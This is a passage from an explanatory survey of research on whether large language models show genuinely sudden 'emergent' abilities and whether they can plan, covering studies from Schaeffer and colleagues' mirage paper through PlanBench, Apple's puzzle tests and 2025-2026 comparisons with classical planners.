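
accuracy ≈ pᴸ = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

This formula has no jumps, but on the usual graph, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the model's size by ten, the curve for a long answer stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply.

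Small tests make the effect worse. A model that solves 3% of problems will score zero on a 20-problem test more than half the time, so it seems unable to do the task at all. Gaps between the sizes of the available models can also make a steep but continuous improvement look like a sudden jump.

We can apply the argument to the addition scores by treating each sum as three independent tokens. Taking the cube roots of 1%, 8% and 80% gives 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93 for p. Between 6 billion and 13 billion parameters, p rises by about 0.19 for each doubling of the model's size, and between 13 billion and 175 billion by about 0.13. By this calculation, progress did not speed up. We assumed the formula, so the calculation can't confirm it, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. But even without the calculation, the three scores don't show that the rise was sudden,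 because OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### Tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact scoring produced the familiar jump on longer answers, but scoring the same answers by the number of token changes needed to correct them showed steady improvement. On a larger set of problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

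"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported jumps. BIG-Bench's creators used 39 main measures, and at most five showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled by hand as emergent appeared under two measures. One requires the exact answer, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. This suggests that the measures may have produced the jumps, but the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those two measures. If most did, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause.

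For a more direct test, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored Google's LaMDA models on tasks where their multiple-choice scores had jumped. The jumps disappeared when the scores were based on the probabilities the models gave to the options.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire the ability. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a series correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, though not that it produced any particular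 jump in a language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with so many combinations of task, measure and model family, some will show a jump by chance. (They put the number of combinations in BIG-Bench at about a million, but the figures they give multiply to about 88,000.)

### What the paper claimed and what people heard

In a section on limitations, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that nobody should read the paper as claiming "that large language models cannot display emergent abilities". They also discussed another group's theory that some abilities really appear abruptly, and said both explanations could be true.

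Elsewhere they were less careful. They wrote that three factors could "fully" explain sharp changes and, in a caption, that claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different measure. They ended the abstract of a workshop version with the claim that "alleged emergent abilities disappear with different metrics or better statistics", without mentioning the limits.

The publicity made even stronger claims. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, published an article whose headline called AI's "ostensible" emergent abilities a mirage. It quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", and suggested that readers could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable large models. In February 2024 Quanta Magazine wrote that emergence "vanishes" when abilities are measured differently, but also reported that other scientists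 disagreed.

By then Schaeffer and colleagues had won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The congressional committee that called the 2022 paper "debunked" made a stronger claim than they had, and other researchers also tended to omit the qualification. In March 2026 a presenter at Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group showed a slide with the question "Is this real?" and summarised Schaeffer and colleagues' answer as "no". *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) cites their work for the general claim that scoring largely explains sudden abilities. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* is more cautious. It describes their paper as arguing that emergent abilities "might be" a mirage, and treats the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

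Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the largest GPT-3 model could do sums that the smaller ones usually got wrong. They disputed only that the change was sharp and unpredictable. The word "mirage" in their title probably added to the confusion, because a reader may take it to mean that the models don't really have the abilities.

### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which progress isn't steady even under measures that can register small improvements. This suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, gave them 12 tests, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size.

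Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures. One was simply the probability that the model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used on LaMDA:

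Brier score = average over all questions of Σⱼ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower Brier scores are better. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task.

On an exam with four options per question, each right equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the tested models reached that only after the loss had passed the threshold.

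Du and colleagues estimated that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uninformed guessing on the rescored tasks, though they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores. If the estimate is right, the smooth curve mostly reflects models becoming less overconfident, which weakens the LaMDA result.

A threshold in the loss also implies a threshold in size. If developers train models of different sizes on the same amount of text, the loss follows approximately

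loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^β

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and β are positive constants. Setting the loss equal to the threshold η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability should appear:

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/β)

Smaller models would stay at chance, as Wei and colleagues had described.

Still, Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, with scores climbing gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. The flat stretch before that is hard to explain by scoring, but no score leaps from 8% to 80%. Du and colleagues tried continuous measures only on the two exams, and the 2.2 threshold applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens. Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what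 they could do.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) investigated the effect of the random seed, which most earlier graphs had ignored. The seed is a number that determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training examples. Because training is expensive, researchers usually train one model of each size, so each point on the graph depends on the seed of a single run.

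Researchers trained small transformers to add long numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. The training numbers had up to 35 digits and the test numbers had 40. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, models that could add the longer numbers and models that could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs increased gradually, but the most common score jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore have seen either gradual improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

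The clusters themselves appeared abruptly. Single-layer models never succeeded on the longer numbers at any width tested, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. So the task needs a model of some minimum size, but that minimum can be far below the size at which most runs succeed.

The two clusters of runs did not come from the scoring. They remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any one token of the answer.

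Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test they used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset part of each model to random values and trained 80 versions on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions. When these questions made up 5% of the text, most versions of the smaller model scored close to 0% on MMLU. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every version scored at least around 25%. The larger model needed fewer of the questions. At 10%, the loss on MMLU also split into clusters, and a statistical test found a probability below 0.1% that such a split would arise by chance.

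A model can get 25% on MMLU by guessing. The main difference between the clusters was therefore whether a model had learned to reply with one of the four options, not how much it knew about history or law. This is a real but modest discontinuity in behaviour. The addition experiment is better evidence that an individual model either learns a method or doesn't, while the chance of learning it grows steadily with size.

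### Sudden and predictable at once

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharp transition and could explain it. They wrote short biographies of hundreds of thousands of invented people, giving each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed these into ordinary web text. They then asked models to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

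Models with 70 million parameters memorised almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, went from almost nothing at 30% to about 80% of the facts at 40%. Even after training on each biography about 3,000 times, a 70-million-parameter model memorised almost none when biographies made up 20% of the text. The researchers also found a sharp threshold when they kept the mixture fixed and varied the size of the model. The same transitions appeared in the loss on new text, so exact scoring cannot be the cause.

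Gu and colleagues compare a model to someone packing a rucksack. The model can store only so much, and training lowers the total loss most by storing whatever reduces it most for the space it takes up. If biographies make up a fraction r of the text, they become worth storing when

r × (loss saved on biographies per unit of space) > (1 − r) × (loss saved on web text per unit of space)

A small model still has many common patterns in web text to learn, and storing those is more useful than storing biographies. As the model grows, it has already stored the most useful patterns, so storing another one helps less. The biographies are all about equally useful, so once a model is large enough for one to be worth storing, many are.

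If the argument is right, the critical fraction should fall as a power of the model's size. Experiments on the biographies and on facts from Wikipedia matched this prediction, so researchers could estimate the critical fraction for a larger model from smaller ones. Most of these experiments tested memorised facts, but Gu and colleagues saw similar transitions when they mixed problems about the slope of a line into the training data.

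*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes another case, in which several continuous measures, including word length and word variety, changed abruptly at the same time.

### Thousands of models with no jump

The largest study found no sharp transitions. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models from a public leaderboard on six tests, including MMLU, and 4,569 models on six harder tests. Scores changed continuously with model size on all twelve tests, but did not always rise. Further gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones.

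This is good evidence that a random pair of models, one somewhat larger than the other, will seldom show a dramatic difference. It is weaker evidence about models within one family, because the leaderboard mixes models trained on different text and in different ways. If each family had a threshold at a different size, the average over all of them would still rise gradually, as the average over Zhao and colleagues' seeds did. Sun and Wang's statistical method also fits smooth curves, so it would represent a sudden break as a steep slope.

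Pooling can also mislead in the opposite direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that combining easy and hard questions in one score can hide smooth progress on each kind and create an apparent threshold.

### Do the criticisms of the mirage paper hold?

Berti and colleagues reject the conclusion that the jumps disappear. Among other objections, they argue that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model gives 4237 + 5487 as 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is out by 7,000. They are right that 2724 is of little use to someone who needs a correct sum. But Schaeffer and colleagues were asking whether the models' answers changed abruptly with size, and the number of wrong digits is informative for that purpose. The disagreement is about which measure should be called "ability", and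 Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want.

Berti and colleagues also object that the graph of accuracy on larger tests has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than one from 1% to 10%. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the large gain had disappeared. However, the last two models on the graph have 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. A large gain between them could have been sudden or gradual, and the graph could not show which with either a logarithmic or a linear axis.

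They then point to tasks such as translation from French, where scores jumped even under measures that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues had relied on similar evidence. These measures include BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words and phrases in an answer with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated a common version of each and found that a slight rise in the rate of wrong tokens, for example from 5% to 10%, sharply lowers the score. A jump in BLEU could therefore still be an artefact of scoring. Wei and colleagues also saw jumps under a third measure, BLEURT, which the simulations did not cover.

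Another complaint concerns the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence in BIG-Bench, which divides the difference between the best and worst scores by a typical difference between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues say Schaeffer's paper counted only values above 100 as emergent, and suggest that values from 20 to 100 might also qualify. But the passage that defines the formula gives no cut-off. Berti and colleagues' own example of a jump, with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, comes to 8.5, which is below even 20. The finding about the two measures came from Wei's hand-labelled list, so it doesn't depend on the formula.

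Two other criticisms are sound. Schaeffer and colleagues say that their mathematical model matches the GPT-3 results "qualitatively", but they did not test this statistically. They also rescored LaMDA on only four tasks, one of which had never shown a jump, according to Berti and colleagues. The paper established that scoring can explain a jump and probably does explain the one in arithmetic, but it covered too few tasks to settle whether scoring explains emergent abilities in general.

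### Why a graph of scores may not be enough

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that both papers misuse the word "emergence". In physics, a property is emergent when a system becomes organised in a way that allows a simpler description. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. Such a description does not have to appear suddenly, and a sudden improvement is not enough to establish emergence. A computer program may fail until its programmer adds the last missing part, and then work perfectly.

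For a language model, they would require evidence of a simplified internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without referring to individual parameters. Such evidence is especially important because training adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous amount of human text. A high score might come from a compact method the model developed, or from a vast number of separate adjustments that amount to programming it for the task. A graph of scores, whether smooth or steep, looks the same in either case.

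Their own candidates include Othello-GPT's internal board, which appeared in a single network and did not depend on increasing size. They call the evidence that the network uses this board weak, which is hard to reconcile with the interventions that changed the network's moves. They have better grounds for doubting that the board is a compressed model, because the network seems to use many separate rules. Berti and colleagues have adopted the requirement for a mechanism and say researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list against it.

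The requirement would make "emergence" a more precise term, but it doesn't replace the question that Wei and colleagues raised. A developer may still need to forecast whether the next model will be able to write a working computer virus, even if nobody can say whether a compact mechanism would produce that ability.

### Where the dispute stands

Nobody in this debate denies that larger models could do things that smaller ones could not, but there is some disagreement about how many separate abilities this involves. As Berti and colleagues report, Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks and found that, without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than chance on all but two of the tasks. They concluded that the apparent abilities came mainly from a general skill at learning from examples in the prompt. The models they tested, including GPT-3 and Falcon,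 are now old, and reasoning models have since solved difficult problems without such examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends comparing results with examples, without them, and with instructions alone before attributing an ability to pretraining.

The model size at which an ability appears is also less fixed than the early graphs suggested. Du and colleagues note that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained on more and better-filtered text, later outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

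Researchers widely accept that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look abrupt. The broader claim that every jump disappears under a continuous measure is wrong. Gu and colleagues saw sharp transitions in the loss, and Zhao and colleagues found that the loss splits into clusters. These results come from fairly small models, many trained on artificial tasks, so they don't show how many of the jumps reported in 2022 were genuine.

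The least settled question is whether progress can be predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues called it predictable because it looked smooth across existing models, but a smooth curve can still be hard to extend to future ones. If a forecaster expects the next model to get each token right with probability 0.9 and the true figure is 0.8, the forecast chance of getting a whole five-token answer right will be 59%, and the actual chance 33%.

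*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a better way to predict when an ability will appear. The researchers train small models further on the task itself, which can bring out the ability at a smaller size, and use the results to estimate when larger models will show it without the extra training. They tested this on MMLU, the school mathematics problems and two other tests, and report that they accurately predicted when larger models would rise above chance by using models that were still at chance. The larger models already existed, however, so the researchers were checking the method against known results rather than forecasting what models that had not yet been trained would do.

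## Can language models plan?

Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting position to a given goal, which is different from the look-ahead in Haiku's couplets. From 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State University argued that language models could not plan, and for two years almost every result supported them. In 2026 a language model solved more problems on a difficult planning test than the best specialised planning program in the comparison.

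### Three blocks on a table

Much of the evidence comes from Blocksworld, a standard exercise in which a hand rearranges coloured blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can only take a block that has nothing on top of it. Its four actions are picking up a block from the table, putting one down on the table, stacking one on another block, and unstacking one from another.

Suppose the red block is on the blue one, and the yellow block is on the table by itself. The goal is a tower with blue on yellow and yellow on red. A solver who clears the blue block and puts it straight onto yellow will have to take it off again, because yellow must go onto red first. The shortest plan has six steps:

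| Step | Plain names | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack red from blue | feast a from b |
| 2 | put down red | succumb a |
| 3 | pick up yellow | attack c |
| 4 | stack yellow on red | overcome c from a |
| 5 | pick up blue | attack b |
| 6 | stack blue on yellow | overcome b from c |

The last column gives the same plan in the vocabulary of Mystery Blocksworld, the obfuscated version. The starting position is "province a, province c, harmony, a craves b, planet b, planet c". "Province" means that nothing is on top of a block, "harmony" that the hand is empty, "craves" that one block is on another, and "planet" that a block is on the table. The prompt gives the rules in these words without defining them. For example, attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony. The rules are enough to solve the problem, but they look nothing like rules for stacking blocks.

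A program called a validator checks the plan. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it), facts that it makes true and facts that it makes false. If s is the set of facts that hold now, then

action a is allowed if pre(a) ⊆ s

next state = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The validator checks each step of the plan from the starting position, and accepts the plan if every action is allowed and the final state contains the goal. A plan that began by picking up the blue block would fail at step 1 because the red block is on top of the blue one.

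Any valid plan passes, even if it is longer than necessary. In one example from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), GPT-4 moved a block unnecessarily, and its six-step plan counted as a success although four steps would have been enough.

### PlanBench and the Mystery problems

PlanBench is the test that Kambhampati's group built from such problems. They first circulated it in June 2022 under the title *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. It has about 26,000 prompts, covering Blocksworld and a logistics problem with trucks and aeroplanes, each in plain and obfuscated versions. Most prompts include a worked example. These are some of the Blocksworld scores for GPT-4 and an older model, InstructGPT-3:

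| Task | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Find the cheapest plan | 33.0% | 5.8% |
| Judge whether a given plan works, and say why not | 58.6% | 12.0% |
| Predict the state after given actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Find a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Solve the worked example again with its goals reordered | 76.8% | 77.8% |

InstructGPT-3 did well only in the last row, where it could copy the plan from the prompt. The fourth row counts more against GPT-4, because that task requires no search, only keeping track of where the blocks are, and GPT-4 got it wrong two times in three.

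In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested ways to improve the models' planning. Asking GPT-4 to write out the state of the table at each step raised its score only to 35.6%. Training GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved problems brought its score to about 20%. Of 50 people who were each given one of the same problems, 39 produced a valid plan.

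Obfuscating the names had by far the largest effect. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems with plain names, one in the Mystery version, and none when random strings replaced the names. Conventional planning programs treat all three versions as the same problem because they don't use the meanings of the names.

The February version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) prints one of GPT-3's failed Mystery plans. Translated back into block-stacking terms, the problem started with block a on b and block d on c, and the goal was to put c on a. GPT-3's plan began by picking up a from the table, although a was on b. It later took c off a, although c had never been on a, and finished by stacking a on c, the reverse of the goal.

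### Universal approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, explained these results by calling language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it. In his account, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of its training text, rather than looking up stored text exactly, as a database does. He called this universal approximate retrieval. It can produce new combinations, which look creative, but it does not guarantee that they are correct.

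Kambhampati divided planning into knowing which actions exist and what they do, and assembling them into a sequence in which no step spoils another, for example by putting the blue block on the yellow one too early. He accepted that language models are very good at the first part. He thought that researchers who reported planning abilities had mostly tested only that part, with tasks such as wedding plans that nobody had to execute, or had corrected the model's plans themselves by prompting it again until it got the right answer.

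He did see a use for the models. In an arrangement that he called LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes plans and a validator returns the errors until a plan passes. Valmeekam and colleagues tried this in 2023 on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Within 15 rounds it solved 41 of 50 in Blocksworld and 35 of 50 in logistics, but only 5 of 50 in the Mystery version. (Letting the model check its own plans made matters worse, according to other work from his laboratory.)

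The theory fits the collapse on Mystery problems well. If GPT-4 had searched for a plan by applying the rules, new names should not have mattered so much. But a model may have some ability to apply rules and still lose track of them when "attack" means "pick up". The 50 people were given plain names, so the study doesn't show how many of them could have solved the Mystery versions. GPT-4 also did somewhat better on the Mystery problems when it wrote out each state. It still solved only 54 of 600, but the improvement hinted that written intermediate work might help.

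The essay also protected the theory from some possible counterevidence. Kambhampati wrote that if further training on planning problems raised a model's scores, this would only turn planning into memory-based retrieval, not prove that the model could plan. That suspicion is reasonable when a model trained on three-block problems solves other three-block problems. But if it applied to every kind of training, a trained model would have no way to show that it can plan. The Mystery test was fairer because Kambhampati had said in advance what failure meant, so success would count as evidence too.

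### o1 and a new name for the question

OpenAI released early versions of o1 in September 2024. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, had run them on the same 600 problems. These are the numbers solved without a worked example:

| Model | Plain names | Mystery names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 | – |
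| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Llama's score on the problems with plain names shows that ordinary language models had been improving at Blocksworld, but the improvement had not carried over to the disguised problems at all. It did carry over for o1-preview, and the researchers called the gain "a quantum improvement". In case the Mystery vocabulary was in the training data, they also tested problems disguised with newly generated random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37% of them.

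On 110 larger problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which needed plans of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 24%, mostly those with shorter plans. When problems were altered to make the goal impossible, it labeled only 27% of them unsolvable and produced a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54%. Running o1-preview cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

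The paper's title divided the old question by type of model. According to the title, large language models (LLMs) still couldn't plan. The researchers put o1 in a separate category, large reasoning models (LRMs), following OpenAI's description of it as a new kind of model. They described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an "approximate reasoner". *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a longer study from October 2024, kept this distinction. It recommended using reasoning models to propose plans in LLM-Modulo, because they were much better at generating plans but could still make mistakes.

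Kambhampati quickly changed his assessment when the evidence changed. Whether he also had to give up his earlier claim depends on whether o1 is a language model. OpenAI had disclosed very little about o1 at the time, and he and his colleagues could only guess that its architecture and operation were fundamentally different from an LLM's. Later models make this distinction harder to maintain. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without a long stretch of written reasoning, so the same model would be an LLM on one setting and a large reasoning model (LRM) on the other.

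Results from 2025 suggest that extended reasoning can make little difference on familiar problems. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 problems from past planning competitions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.1% without extended reasoning and 63.4% with it, the same as o1. Most models did well on problems about lifts and badly on problems about a robot bartender that had to keep its glasses clean. Even models without special reasoning training did well on the lift problems, and Goebel and Zips suspected that the solutions were in the models' training data.

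### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from researchers at Apple, argued that reasoning models had a fundamental limit of their own. It tested them on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was Blocksworld. Another was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In the third, Checker Jumping, two rows of counters change places. In the fourth, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

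Shojaee and colleagues tested models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning. They made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both scored close to zero, which the researchers called "complete accuracy collapse".

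The reasoning models also began to write less near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that the model only had to carry it out, the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size.

*The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* soon covered the paper. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, published an essay titled "A knockout blow for LLMs?"

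The best-known reply was Alex Lawsen's short paper *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), for which he credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen objected that the models had run out of room for their answers and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he later said he had meant the paper as a joke and that it was full of errors. Some of its objections were still correct, and Shojaee and colleagues answered several of them in a revised version of their own paper.

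**Output limits.** Lawsen estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write down one move. The full solution to the Tower of Hanoi then takes this much space:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens could not write out the solution for 13 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from their revised version. Even 12 may be too many, since a model that listed the moves both in its reasoning and in its answer would exceed the limit. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the limit was not a problem, as Lawsen acknowledged. He suggested that the models chose to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't explain wrong moves, and in the eight-disk puzzles the first wrong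 move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the same objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks and often moved them back and forth endlessly.

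A model can have the right method for a puzzle and still fail when the solution is long, because every move is another chance to make a mistake. This is LeCun's point about accumulating errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles. At the same error rate per move, it would solve about 3% of the nine-disk puzzles, which is close to what Shojaee and colleagues found. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning broke down at that size.

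Shojaee and colleagues replied that the collapse remained when they made R1 always choose its most probable token. This rules out errors from random sampling, but the most probable token can also be wrong. The position of the errors was better evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made an error before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate would not make early errors more likely in a larger puzzle.

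The objection that some of the puzzles were impossible is completely right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the Apple researchers had tested such cases and scored every answer as a failure. In the revised version, they kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explained that larger puzzles need a bigger boat, which changes the puzzle's structure, and stressed that most of their models had already failed at three pairs, where the solution has 11 moves.

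Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only solvable versions of the puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with two-person boats, which Apple had used for up to three pairs, so not all reasoning models shared the early failure. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, but the larger boat makes the puzzle much easier. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. Difficulty therefore depended on how tightly the rules restricted the solution rather than on its length.

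Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to study the model's own reasoning rather than its use of tools. They were right that reciting a famous algorithm is weak evidence of planning, but so is executing one. A simple rule gives every next move in the puzzle, so asking for a long list of moves mainly tests whether the model can follow the rule hundreds of times without a mistake. A person who knew the rule but gave up after 200 moves would not have shown that they couldn't plan.

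According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, thought the models that wrote less as the puzzles grew were showing good judgement about a task not worth doing by hand. He also asked why anyone should assess them without the code interpreter that ordinary chatbots already have.

A weaker version of the Apple results therefore still holds. Several reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes on solvable puzzles, well within their token limits, even when given the algorithm. The data never supported the conclusion that these models faced "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The study covered only a few models, and its Tower of Hanoi test could not distinguish a failure to find a plan from a failure to write one out accurately.

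### 360 new problems

The most demanding comparison of language models with conventional planners is *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, by the planning researchers Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025). They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with three to five in PlanBench. Some of the solutions were more than 1,000 steps long.

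Each model got one attempt per problem and could not use tools. The prompt contained the rules and the problem in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs read, along with a checklist of common mistakes and worked examples from two other domains. VAL, a widely used validator, checked every plan. The opponent in the first version, from November 2025, was LAMA, an established planner, with 30 minutes per problem. These are the numbers solved by LAMA and GPT-5:

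| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 15 | 45 | 38 |
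| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | **204** | **205** | **152** |

GPT-5 matched LAMA's total because it did much better in two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. LAMA did better in five of the other six. Corrêa and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 was competitive with LAMA on plain problems, and that language models still depended on meaningful names.

The paper's original title had sensibly limited the finding to 2025. A 2026 revision, with a new title, added newer models and a stronger classical planner. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and the best classical planner solved 234, so the conclusion changed from parity with one planner to a lead over the best one tested. GPT-5 again solved 205. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 without reasoning training, solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

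Results on the obfuscated problems improved even more. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems when random strings replaced every name, only 14 fewer than with the original names. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planner, so Gemini nearly matched the best one even without help from the meaning of words. In 2023, the same kind of obfuscation had cut the number of problems GPT-4 solved from 210 to none.

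Individual results in this test are noisy because each model had a single attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 Blocksworld problems with plain names and 28 with random strings in their place, though there is no obvious reason the strings would help. The disguise may also be imperfect, because a model that has read a lot about planning can recognise a well-known domain from the structure of its rules. The revised paper discusses such cases. Recognising Blocksworld lets a model use standard advice about blocks, which can explain part of its score, but the model must still turn that advice into a correct plan of several hundred steps for a new arrangement of hundreds of blocks.

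The long plans are also relevant to the argument about Apple's puzzles. The models in the 2025 version produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps, twice as many as the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi requires. VAL would have rejected any plan with a single wrong step.

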